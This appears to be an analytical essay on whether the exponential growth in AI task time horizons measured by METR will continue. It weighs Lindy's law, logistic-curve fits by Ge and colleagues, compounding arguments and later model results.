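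An older rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives nearly the same answer without assuming a random visit. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes how Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, putting each ball back. If every mixture was equally likely to begin with and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each year of the AI trend counts as a draw and a black ball as a break in the trend, then after seven years without a break, the chance of one is 11% in the next year and 20% over the next two.

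Laplace's version also shows that confidence in a trend can grow without the trend itself becoming more robust. The urn stays the same while the person drawing from it becomes more confident that it holds few black balls.

### When did the trend begin?

The result depends heavily on T, and Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is fairly arbitrary. Here is the same formula with other starting dates, all measured from 2026.

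| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for OpenAI's first GPT model | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% |
| 2023, when METR's faster pace begins | 3 | 40% |
| 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model | 2 | 50% |

The right start date depends on which trend is being forecast. It is reasonable to start in 2019 or earlier when forecasting whether AI will keep improving quickly by one means or another. The four-month doubling time began only in 2023 or 2024, so a forecast that extends it should start then.

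Alexander's own wording supports the later dates. The essay says that the expected time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last did, and a drop in the doubling time from seven months to about four is a change of shape. On that reading, the chance of another change within two years is 40% or 50%. The next change could be a further acceleration.

### The mean, the median and the long tail

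Under the formula, the median remaining time is T, but the mean is infinite because the probability of lasting another x years falls too slowly for its sum over all future years to be finite. A seven-year-old trend would have a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years and a 1% chance of lasting another 693.

Those figures are absurd for exponential growth. At a seven-month doubling time, 63 years is 108 doublings, which would turn a time horizon of one hour into about 3 × 10³² hours, far longer than the age of the universe. Some limit must come before then, and ruling out impossibly long durations makes all the shorter ones more likely. If the trend could not last more than another 20 years, the chance of its ending within two would be 30% instead of 22%. Ord also warns that the far tail dominates any average under this distribution, while the median is much less sensitive to it.

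People often state Lindy's law as a claim about the average, as Alexander does in one place. Ord shows that this is a different law. If the mean remaining time always equals the present age, then the survival probability must be the square of Gott's. Both are cases of the Pareto distribution:

P(remaining time exceeds x) = (T/(T + x))^α

Gott's formula has α = 1, and the version about the mean has α = 2. Ord also discusses a mechanism, suggested by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, that gives α = ½. There, an object's health drifts up and down at random and the object fails when its health drops below some minimum, so anything that has survived for a long time is probably far from the edge. For a trend that is seven years old:

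| Version of the law | α | Median years left | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift in health | ½ | 21 | 12% |
| Median remaining time equals age | 1 | 7 | 22% |
| Mean remaining time equals age | 2 | 2.9 | 40% |

The chance that the trend will end within two years ranges from about 10% (a 2017 start with α = ½) to 75% (a 2024 start with α = 2), depending on the starting date and the Pareto exponent α. Alexander mentions the Pareto assumption behind the 22% figure and says it isn't clear what it would mean for AI.

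### Old dogs and famous trends

The physicist Carlton Caves rejected Gott's derivation. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he agrees that if you come across something in progress and do not know its age, you are as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. But a prediction starts from a known age. Once you know that a trend is seven years old, its chance of reaching nine depends on what share of the trends that reach seven also reach nine, and a random arrival time has no bearing on that share. Gott's formula is right only if survival follows one particular pattern, in which half of the trends that reach seven years also reach 14 and a third reach 21.

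Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and picked the six that were over ten years old. Under Gott's formula, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would die before reaching that age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. The formula should work for a dog picked at random, or for all 24 together, and Gott expected its 95% range to be right for at least 22 of them. Ord's analysis explains how both could be correct. If you asked everyone each year to guess their remaining life and they all gave their current age, half of the guesses would be too low and half too high. But children would guess far too low and pensioners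 far too high. The estimate is well calibrated across a whole population, whatever the pattern of lifetimes, but it can be badly wrong for any member you know something about.

Gott's successful tests are tests of calibration. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in and around Broadway, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the 95% range, which puts the remaining run between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. For a seven-year-old trend, that range extends from about two months to 273 years, so we learn very little from a long run of successes at that level about whether the chance of the trend ending within two years is nearer 10% or 40%.

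The AI trend may be more like one of the old dogs than like one picked at random, because people started to argue about when it would end after it had already gone on for years and produced striking results. If trends in general attract the most attention once they have become large, people will tend to notice them late in their course.

As a simple version of this bias, suppose the chance of noticing a trend rises in proportion to the share of its life that has passed. The survival probability becomes (T/(T + x))², the same as in the version of Lindy's law about the mean, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%. The bias can also go the other way. Gott would not apply the formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. The formula would also underestimate the remaining life of technologies that draw a crowd at their launch.

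Ord shows that Lindy's law also fails when the risk of failure rises exponentially with age, as human mortality does in later life. The law can still hold when the risk rises steadily, as long as people are unsure how large the risk is. A trend that needs exponentially more computing power and money to continue could well face an exponentially rising risk. If it does, seven good years would be weaker evidence about the next two than Lindy's law implies.

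Caves concludes that forecasters should use Gott's formula only when they cannot identify any time scale in the process, and should otherwise use the time scales. Alexander sets much the same condition for Lindy's law, offering it only to people who treat AI as a black box. According to his essay, the forecasters who do model AI think that companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years by building more data centres, but are less sure about what follows. Their estimate depends on construction schedules and budgets, which anyone can check, and someone who accepts it no longer needs the 22% figure.

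## The case that the curve is already flattening

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the exponential trend may have already begun to end. They fitted a different curve to METR's own data and concluded that time horizons had passed their inflection point in the middle of 2025.

### One S-curve, or two multiplied together

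Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their day, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They adjusted the curve's ceiling, steepness and date to fit the data, which put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, about five months before the last model.

They show the ceiling in a graph without giving a figure for it, but we can estimate it roughly. The curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025, and it has to pass near Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour in February 2025 and GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August. A curve that meets these conditions levels off at about three and a half hours.

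Their second model comes with an explanation of why growth might flatten. Ge and colleagues think that much of the recent progress came from reasoning, meaning that developers train a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI introduced this with o1-preview in September 2024. Before that, the "base" models had improved exponentially as companies added data and made the models larger, until the cost of going further became prohibitive. On this account, reasoning arrived in time to keep the overall trend going. The model multiplies the two:

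h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much b and r contribute. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. Over time, b and r follow logistic curves. In the fit, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve has its on 6 June 2026, four months after the date on the paper.

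Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for b and r, and splines, flexible curves made of joined pieces. To compare the fits, they averaged the squared gaps between each curve and METR's estimates for each model. METR's horizons are in minutes, so the square root of that average gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) | What the fit was to |
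|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 | Horizons in minutes |
| Base × reasoning, logistic | 203.69 | 14 | Passes and failures on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 | Logarithms of horizons |
| Base × reasoning, splines | 511.80 | 23 | Passes and failures on tasks |
| Base × reasoning, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 | Passes and failures on tasks |

By this measure the single logistic curve wins easily, and the error of METR's exponential is twelve times as large.

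Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth a plausible view and say they aim to show that existing forecasts of it are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, lists the work in its 2026 programme as a position paper, a format for arguing a point of view. That version, *Position*, keeps this modest aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. But its title is bolder, changing from a question in the February version to a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

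### How a product of S-curves can pass for an exponential

The paper's theorem concerns what happens when several technologies multiply one another and each follows its own S-curve. Take k logistic curves of equal steepness, space their inflection points α apart, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and σ is the function METR uses to turn numbers into probabilities. Ge and colleagues prove that if α is at least 2, the product grows in proportion to e^(kx) up to time zero, a little before the first inflection point. It keeps growing until the last inflection point, at x = kα, and from then on stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling, so it can double at most twice more.

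When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add, which helps explain the theorem. Each curve starts out growing at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and its rate drops towards zero around its own inflection point. With three curves whose inflection points are 4 units of time apart, the product's growth rate starts at 3, falls to about 2 midway between the first and second inflection points and about 1 midway between the second and third, and is 0.1 two units after the last. Shortly before the end, the product is still multiplying even though two of its three components have stopped improving.

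However, the growth rate in this theorem only falls, so the product, like a single logistic curve, cannot reproduce the faster doubling since 2023. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up because it differs slightly from that product. Its second factor is 1 + γ₂r, which stays close to 1 while reasoning is poor and starts to grow only once reasoning makes a real difference. This model fits the history better, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

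### Errors in minutes and errors in multiples

Much of the single logistic curve's lead comes from measuring errors in minutes. A curve that misses GPT-5's horizon by 10% is off by about 14 minutes, or 188 when squared. A curve that puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds when the true figure is two seconds is off by a factor of ten, but that is only 18 seconds, or 0.09 when squared in minutes. The 10% error therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold one. METR fitted its line to logarithms, where the tenfold error counts nearly 600 times as much as the 10% one.

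The logistic fit depends mostly on the models of 2024 and 2025. Horizons doubled more than ten times between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and those doublings are most of the evidence for exponential growth, but the models that produced them have very little influence on the fitted curve.

As a result, the curve fits the early years badly. Horizons doubled every four to four and a half months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, which were released on either side of the curve's inflection point in June 2025. A logistic curve's relative growth rate has halved by its inflection point, so the fitted curve must have started with a doubling time of about two months, compared with METR's long-run figure of seven months. At that pace, extending the curve back to 2019 gives GPT-2 a horizon of well under a thousandth of a second. GPT-2's actual horizon was only two seconds, so this miss adds almost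 nothing to the squared error.

So the fit shows a slowdown from a pace that METR never observed. Growth in 2025 was unusually fast compared with METR's observed pace. This may also be why METR's own logistic fit disagrees. Ge and colleagues report that this fit, discussed in an appendix to METR's 2025 paper, puts the inflection point far in the future.

The comparison of errors has other problems, most of which Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They tested every curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. METR's line has two parameters, the single logistic has three, and the product of two logistic curves has six, and extra parameters nearly always reduce the error on the data used for fitting. Unlike the logistic curves, METR's line was not fitted to minimise errors in minutes. An exponential fitted that way would have scored better, but the paper doesn't include one.

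The largest error in the table shows how much the result depends on what a model is fitted to. It belongs to the product of two exponentials, which becomes a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero and so could have matched METR's line almost exactly. Its error is still more than eight times that of METR's line. Ge and colleagues had fitted it to passes and failures on individual tasks, but measured its error in minutes. When two exponential fits can have such different errors, the table is a poor guide to whether an exponential or an S-curve is the right shape.

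The date at which base models levelled off has even less support. The fitted base curve has its inflection point in November 2024, but nearly all the leading models in the data from after October 2024 are reasoning models. Their horizons reflect only the product of the two factors, so there is little direct evidence about base models after that month.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

METR doesn't fit a logistic trend to time horizons because it has seen no slowdown in their growth and because the fitted ceiling is very sensitive to small errors in early data.

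Suppose a forecaster has three measurements at equal intervals. The first is one hour, the second is two hours, and the third falls short of four hours by a fraction s. Only one logistic curve passes through all three points, and its ceiling is

ceiling = 1/s hours

Suppose we fit a logistic curve to three evenly spaced measurements, the first two of which are one hour and two hours. If the third is 1% short of four hours, the curve's ceiling is 100 hours. At 5% short the ceiling is 20 hours, and at 20% short it is five. If the third measurement is four hours or more, no logistic curve fits, so there is no ceiling to estimate.

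METR's measurements are much too rough to distinguish unlimited growth from growth with a ceiling. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical model. It says the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In the example above, lowering the last measurement by 20% is enough to change the result from unlimited growth to a five-hour ceiling.

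Errors that all the models share don't bend the curve. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

An error that grows with task length is more troublesome. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals on its harder tasks. If it had, they would have finished sooner than typical experts, and METR would have rated the long tasks as shorter than it should. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low, which on a graph would look much like the start of a plateau.

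In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Stuart Armstrong and three co-authors studied what happens when people fit S-curves too early. They simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the total number of cases as it grew. Before the real inflection point, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. Because a logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level.

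Armstrong's post *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains why the ceiling is so hard to see. When a logistic curve doubles from 1% to 2% of its ceiling, its growth rate falls only from 99% to 98% of the original, and a forecaster has to detect that change in noisy data. If the slowdown starts late, even perfect data won't help a forecaster predict it. In one pair of simulated epidemics, the case counts match for 18 days and then separate sharply, because immunity levels and incubation periods in most of the population differ between the two simulations.

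Knowing the starting growth rate helps in estimating a logistic curve's ceiling. In another experiment, Armstrong's group estimated the ceiling from five noisy points on the rising half of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, although any single estimate was much less certain than the average. For time horizons, the information about the starting growth rate comes from the early models, and a fit in raw minutes discards nearly all of it.

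S-curve forecasts have often predicted a slowdown too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. For decades, forecasters kept predicting an imminent world peak while production continued to rise. In July 2020, Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic model to Covid-19 and predicted a peak that October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high.

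The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues has its inflection point within months of the last data point and a ceiling about one and a half times GPT-5's horizon. Early S-curve fits tend to look like this whether or not growth is about to slow, so the result is weak evidence that growth was about to slow.

### The models that came next

Ge and colleagues write that as more data become available, it will be critical to check which models forecast progress more accurately. METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but Opus 4.5 is not among the paper's 15 models. The estimate is above the curve's ceiling of about three and a half hours, though its uncertainty interval extends well below that ceiling.

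On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate after the March correction was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because METR has few very long tasks and had to guess how long people would need for many of them. But even the bottom of the interval is well above three and a half hours.

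METR had enlarged its task collection in the meantime, so the new estimates are not strictly comparable with the old ones, but the change is too small to overturn the evidence of flattening. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by only about a tenth with the new tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR combined old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest.

Opus 4.6's horizon was also above the exponential trend. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onward, they would have reached a little over four hours by early February 2026. If they had doubled every four months, they would have reached about six and a half hours, which is at least inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

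In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves, ahead of the solar and birth-rate forecasts. A graph in the essay marks the next model with a star for comparison with the projected curve. The ranking is deserved as a judgement on the single logistic curve, but it is a little harsh on the paper, which presented the curve as an alternative that the data allowed and explicitly described a plateau as uncertain.

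The product of two S-curves needs a separate test. Its path stays close to METR's line until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6's result, which was far above both, does not favour either. Starting from GPT-5's horizon and doubling every seven months gives a little over six hours by June 2026. The reasoning curve is then at its midpoint and the base curve is nearly flat, so the product can only slightly more than double again, to perhaps 15 hours. Opus 4.6 may have come close to that in February, which makes the ceiling look low.

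METR then had trouble measuring anything higher. METR (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with the 16-hour limit on reliable estimates. The product model would flatten at about that level, so METR could no longer tell clearly from these tasks whether the curve had flattened.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues allowed a better test because its tasks were much longer. According to Newsroom America, it found that some abilities were still improving exponentially more than five months after the reasoning curve's supposed inflection point, though models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. The continued exponential improvement counts against the product model too, but less heavily than Opus 4.6 counts against the single logistic, because by November the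 product model and METR's line had been diverging for only a few months.

### Growth that needs new breakthroughs

The paper's strongest argument doesn't depend on either fit. Ge and colleagues suggest reading METR's extrapolation as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep sustaining exponential growth. They accept that this prediction is sensible, since breakthroughs have been common over the past decade. But another breakthrough isn't guaranteed, and under their model, exponential growth ends when breakthroughs stop coming.

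If reasoning levelled off, the effect on the trend would depend on how fast base models are still improving. The two contributions multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose that better base models still double the horizon every seven months and that reasoning has raised the overall pace to one doubling every four. Reasoning then contributes a doubling about every nine months, and without further gains from it, growth would fall back to the seven-month pace. If base models have already levelled off, as Ge and colleagues believe, reasoning accounts for all of the current growth, and the trend stops when reasoning levels off. We can't tell from METR's data which is true while nearly all the leading models combine better base models with reasoning.

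Independent evidence supports treating reasoning as a separate source of growth. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check the answers, so developers can improve reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 revision, predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. A company can increase a small part of its budget much faster than the whole, but only while that part remains small. This constraint is a better reason to expect a slowdown than a bend in a fitted curve, because it explains why growth would slow and roughly when it should happen. The post predicts a return to slower growth, not a plateau.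 METR's finding in November that growth was still exponential does not contradict this, since a horizon that doubles every seven months is also growing exponentially.

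## Why a short exponential differs from sustained compounding

One commenter in the online discussion of Schrittwieser's essay argued that it wouldn't amount to much if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace for another year or two and then slowed down. The commenter called exponential growth over the short term "very uninteresting" and wrote that it becomes exciting only when it can compound.

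The commenter's example is an investment that pays 500% a year, compounded daily. The fine print limits the offer to one week, which the commenter thought would make it worse than a savings account.

### One week at 500% a year

A yearly rate of 500% is 1.37% a day. In seven days the money grows by a factor of

(1 + 5/365)⁷ ≈ 1.10

so $1,000 becomes about $1,100. A full year at that rate would have turned it into about $143,000. (If 500% is the gain after a year of compounding, the week yields only 3.5%.)

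A savings account that pays 4% a year turns $1,000 into $1,040 after one year, while an investor who gained 10% in one week and then earned nothing still has $1,100. The savings account takes about 2.4 years to catch up. If the investor instead moves the $1,100 into the same savings account at the end of the week, they stay about 10% ahead permanently. If they also had a week with a 10% gain every year, their money would grow by about 14% a year. Similarly, a series of new methods can keep a trend going after each one levels off.

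So the objection depends on how long the investor waits and whether they can reinvest the gain. Ability is also more like a pay rise than cash in a drawer, because it stays useful even if no further gain follows. If progress stopped tomorrow, a model that can do eight-hour programming tasks could go on doing them for years.

The example also makes the short run look shorter than it is. At 1.37% a day, money doubles in 51 days, so a week is about a seventh of a doubling. Compounding adds only about $4 of the $100 earned in that week, because simple interest, paid only on the original $1,000, would have earned $96.

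Over two years, METR's trend gives 3.4 doublings at the seven-month doubling time and 5.6 at the 4.3-month doubling time measured since 2023. The investor would have to sustain the 500% rate for about six months to get 3.4 doublings and about nine months to get 5.6.

### Three meanings of compounding

People disagree partly because they use "compounding" to mean different things: growth at a constant percentage rate, growth that keeps up that rate for many doublings, or growth whose output drives further growth. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

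"Exponential" simply means growing at a constant percentage rate. Cook (2008), in *Exponential growth doesn’t mean what you think it means*, complains that most people use the word for anything very fast, although exponential growth can also be very slow. For example, a savings account that earns 4% a year grows exponentially but takes almost 18 years to double.

A very fast growth rate can be a sign that the growth must end soon. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, which is what about 45% a month would come to over a full year. At that rate, the revenue of a company that started with $10 billion a year would exceed the world economy's annual output in little more than two years. The figure can correctly describe several months of sales, but it is a poor basis for planning the next several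 years.

Sustained compounding needs many doublings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated, according to the blog Farnam Street, that computing power has doubled roughly 32 times since the first computers, a factor of about four billion. Over such long periods, how long growth lasts matters more than how fast it is. If time horizons doubled every 4.3 months for two years and then stopped, they would end up 48 times as long. A quantity that kept doubling every two years would pass 48 times its starting value after about 11 years and continue to grow.

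In feedback growth, the thing produced helps produce more of itself. *Almost all growth is exponential growth* gives pigeons, companies and bike clubs as examples of things that grow in proportion to their current size. The post also says that once the exponential phase ends, growth basically stops, with no long linear phase in between. This does not always hold, since solar market growth took at least two years to fall from 85% to 12%, but it is another reason not to expect much warning.

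A graph of past growth can't show whether feedback caused it. Suppose Anna and Ben each open an account with $100. Anna's account pays 100% interest a year. Ben's pays no interest, but every year he deposits as much as the account already holds. Both balances grow from $100 to $200, $400 and $800, forming the same straight line on a logarithmic scale. If both then lose their jobs and Ben can no longer make deposits, Anna's balance still rises to $1,600 the next year, while Ben's stays at $800.

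The examples so far all grew at a roughly constant percentage rate, but they differ in the other two respects.

| Example | Doublings | Does the growth feed on its own output? |
|---|---|---|
| 500% investment, held for a week | 0.14 | Yes, interest earns interest |
| Ben's account over three years | 3 | No |
| Computing power since the first computers | About 32 | Partly, since engineers use computers to design chips |
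| Time horizons, 2019 to April 2025 | Nearly 12 | Disputed |

The commenter's investment does feed on its own output, so what it lacks is time. Time horizons are the opposite case. They have already doubled many times, which is more than the objection allows for, but the early doublings could have come entirely from outside money and computing power, like Ben's deposits. (AI may have started to contribute since then, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether it has.)

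A short-run trend shows only that growth has had a constant percentage rate so far. METR's January 2026 time-horizon estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which is about six and a half doublings. Growth was fast and fairly steady for nearly three years, but the estimates don't show that another six doublings are coming, or that growth would continue if investors stopped paying for larger data centres.

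### How near is nearly there?

Another participant replied that the trend doesn't need to last long to matter. They argued that models were already very close to matching human experts in many fields, that one or two more years of growth would take them well past that point, and that even a little more growth on the same trend would profoundly affect the economy.

The table shows how far two years would take a model with an eight-hour time horizon, counting 40 hours to a working week.

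| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in two years | Eight hours becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, METR's long-run trend | 3.4 | 11 times | 2 working weeks |
| 4.3 months, METR's trend since 2023 | 5.6 | 48 times | 10 working weeks |
| 3.6 months, or tenfold a year | 6.7 | 100 times | 20 working weeks |

Compounding accounts for most of this growth, even over two years. If horizons gained the same number of minutes every month as they did at the start, they would grow by a factor of 3.4 at the slowest pace in the table and 5.6 at the fastest.

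The 4.3-month doubling time is 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161, so two years of growth could multiply the starting value by anywhere from 23 to about 110. METR also fitted a trend to models released since 2024 and got a doubling time of 89 days, which would give a factor of about 300 over two years. That trend is a weak basis for a two-year forecast because it covers such a short period.

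Whether two years are enough depends on the size of the gap, meaning the factor by which ability still has to grow:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A tenfold gap takes 23 months to close at a seven-month doubling time, 14 months at 4.3 months and 12 months at the fastest pace. The time needed grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a mistake about the gap's size changes the date relatively little. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks, which METR leaves out of its task lengths, raises models' horizons by 28–47%. At a 4.3-month doubling time, that moves the date of any threshold by only about two months.

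This helps the threshold reply as long as growth continues. It also means that if someone has underestimated the gap, closing it will take more doublings than they expected. If the underestimate is large enough, their claim about the next two years becomes a claim about sustained compounding.

### Errors that no expert would make

Several people denied that models were anywhere near expert level. One wrote that experts don't make the same routine errors, and that people who work in the fields benchmarks cover can point to many cases of models making things up in a way no expert would. This commenter considered trustworthiness part of expertise, along with competence. Another compared the models to an extremely well-read junior colleague who knows all the tricks but not when to use them.

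Some of this is reliability, which METR's formula can convert into a number of doublings. With a β of 1, a model has a 99% chance of success only on tasks 99 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so a model with an eight-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. A lower β makes the gap larger.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But it expects them to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% horizons. If they do, the formula gives the extra wait after a model reaches 50% success on tasks of some length:

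| Success rate needed | Further doublings | Wait at 7 months | Wait at 4.3 months | Wait at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 14 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 3.2 | 22 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 46 months | 29 months | 24 months |

An employer who needs 80% reliability can reasonably hope to get it within two years on any of these trends. One who needs 99% has to wait two to four years, so the threshold reply is much weaker for work such as unsupervised changes to a hospital's prescribing software.

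A job requires less reliability when the work is easy to check. If a computer can test each answer, a user can discard the failures and try again. With a 50% chance of success on each attempt, seven independent attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. In practice, repeated attempts help less than that because failures aren't independent. GPT-5 failed on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts at those tasks wouldn't help.

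The complaint about strange errors also matters most when checking work. A manager who knows an accountant's usual mistakes can look for those, but if a model may invent an invoice, the manager has to check everything, even when the model makes fewer mistakes overall. On work that calls for judgement, it may be hard to get even one acceptable answer. When METR had models design new AI evaluations in November 2026, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

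The gap is also larger if benchmark tasks are easier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own internal work. That is about five doublings, which take almost three years at the seven-month pace and nearly two at the 4.3-month pace. This calculation assumes both horizons grow equally fast, but Naam argues that the real-world one is growing much more slowly.

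Expert-level scores may not be the right threshold for economic effects. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, the set of professional tasks that Schrittwieser used, but the economic impact of AI remained muted, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. This is evidence against the claim that a little more growth is bound to have profound effects, though businesses may need more time to change how they work.

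### If the goal is close, why does the growth need to be exponential?

One reply to the threshold argument was that people wouldn't be talking about exponential growth if models were almost at expert level, because a small gap can close without it. That reason is correct. With a seven-month doubling time, a twofold gap closes in seven months if growth is exponential and in ten if it is linear from the same starting speed.

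Exponential growth closes a tenfold gap in just under two years, while linear growth takes about seven and a half. A model with a 16-hour horizon is less than four doublings away from a 160-hour one on a logarithmic scale but 90% short of it on a linear scale, so people who call the goal close and people who call it distant can both be right.

The next two years may still be important, however. If the goal is so near that linear growth would reach it, the threshold argument requires even weaker assumptions than its author made. But the reply does show that the author should say how large the gap is, because "very close" could mean a factor of two or fifty.

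### Which decisions depend on which kind of growth

The next two years matter most to people who can change their plans afterwards. A software company deciding whether to renew a one-year AI contract needs to know roughly what models will do during that year, and it can cancel if the trend breaks. Similarly, if METR wants a test to remain useful for two years, it should prepare for horizons 11 to 100 times as long as today's, and it will have wasted some effort if growth stops early. A final-year student looking for a first job should also care more about the next two years than about where the trend eventually levels off.

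Sustained compounding matters when people must commit now but most of the benefits come much later. A two-year forecast is little help to someone building a power station for data centres who expects to earn the money back over 20 years. It is also little help to a school-leaver choosing a profession for the next 40 years, or to a finance ministry counting on AI to raise economic growth for decades.

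A long-lived investment doesn't always need long-lived growth. A power station can still pay for itself if demand for computing power levels off and stays high, but its builder will have trouble repaying money borrowed on the assumption that demand would keep doubling. The risk of relying on a trend therefore depends partly on whether a plan needs model ability to reach a certain level or to keep rising.

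The short run may sometimes determine what happens in the long run. Suppose another bank pays 8% a year but accepts only deposits above $1,050. The investor with $1,000 can't open an account there at first, but can after one week at the 500% rate. That week permanently raises the rate the investor can earn, even though the original offer has ended.

Automated AI research could be a threshold of this kind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in the group now expect this in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before November 2026, the forecaster with the shortest timelines gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

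If they are right, a trend that lasts only one more year could be enough to start strong feedback growth. This would depend on how much faster research goes when AI does it and on whether new ideas become harder to find. A government that usually takes two years to pass a law, and wants rules in force before that growth starts, would have to begin drafting before anyone can answer those questions.

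## How forecasts from AI benchmark trends have turned out

Forecasters have been publicly extending METR's trend since March 2025. Of the predictions whose dates have passed, most were too low, and the ones that were too high assumed that growth would speed up sharply within months. The predictions are harder to score because METR has since revised its measurements.

### How METR's doubling time has changed

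In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the faster pace was then one doubling every three to five months, but this estimate was based on only six data points.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time now depends heavily on which models the trend line covers.

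| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row hardly changed, partly because it still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the middle row, the doubling time fell by a fifth even though the two trends cover mostly the same models. The new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones stronger. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, there were 5.7 doublings on the old tasks and 6.5 on the new ones.

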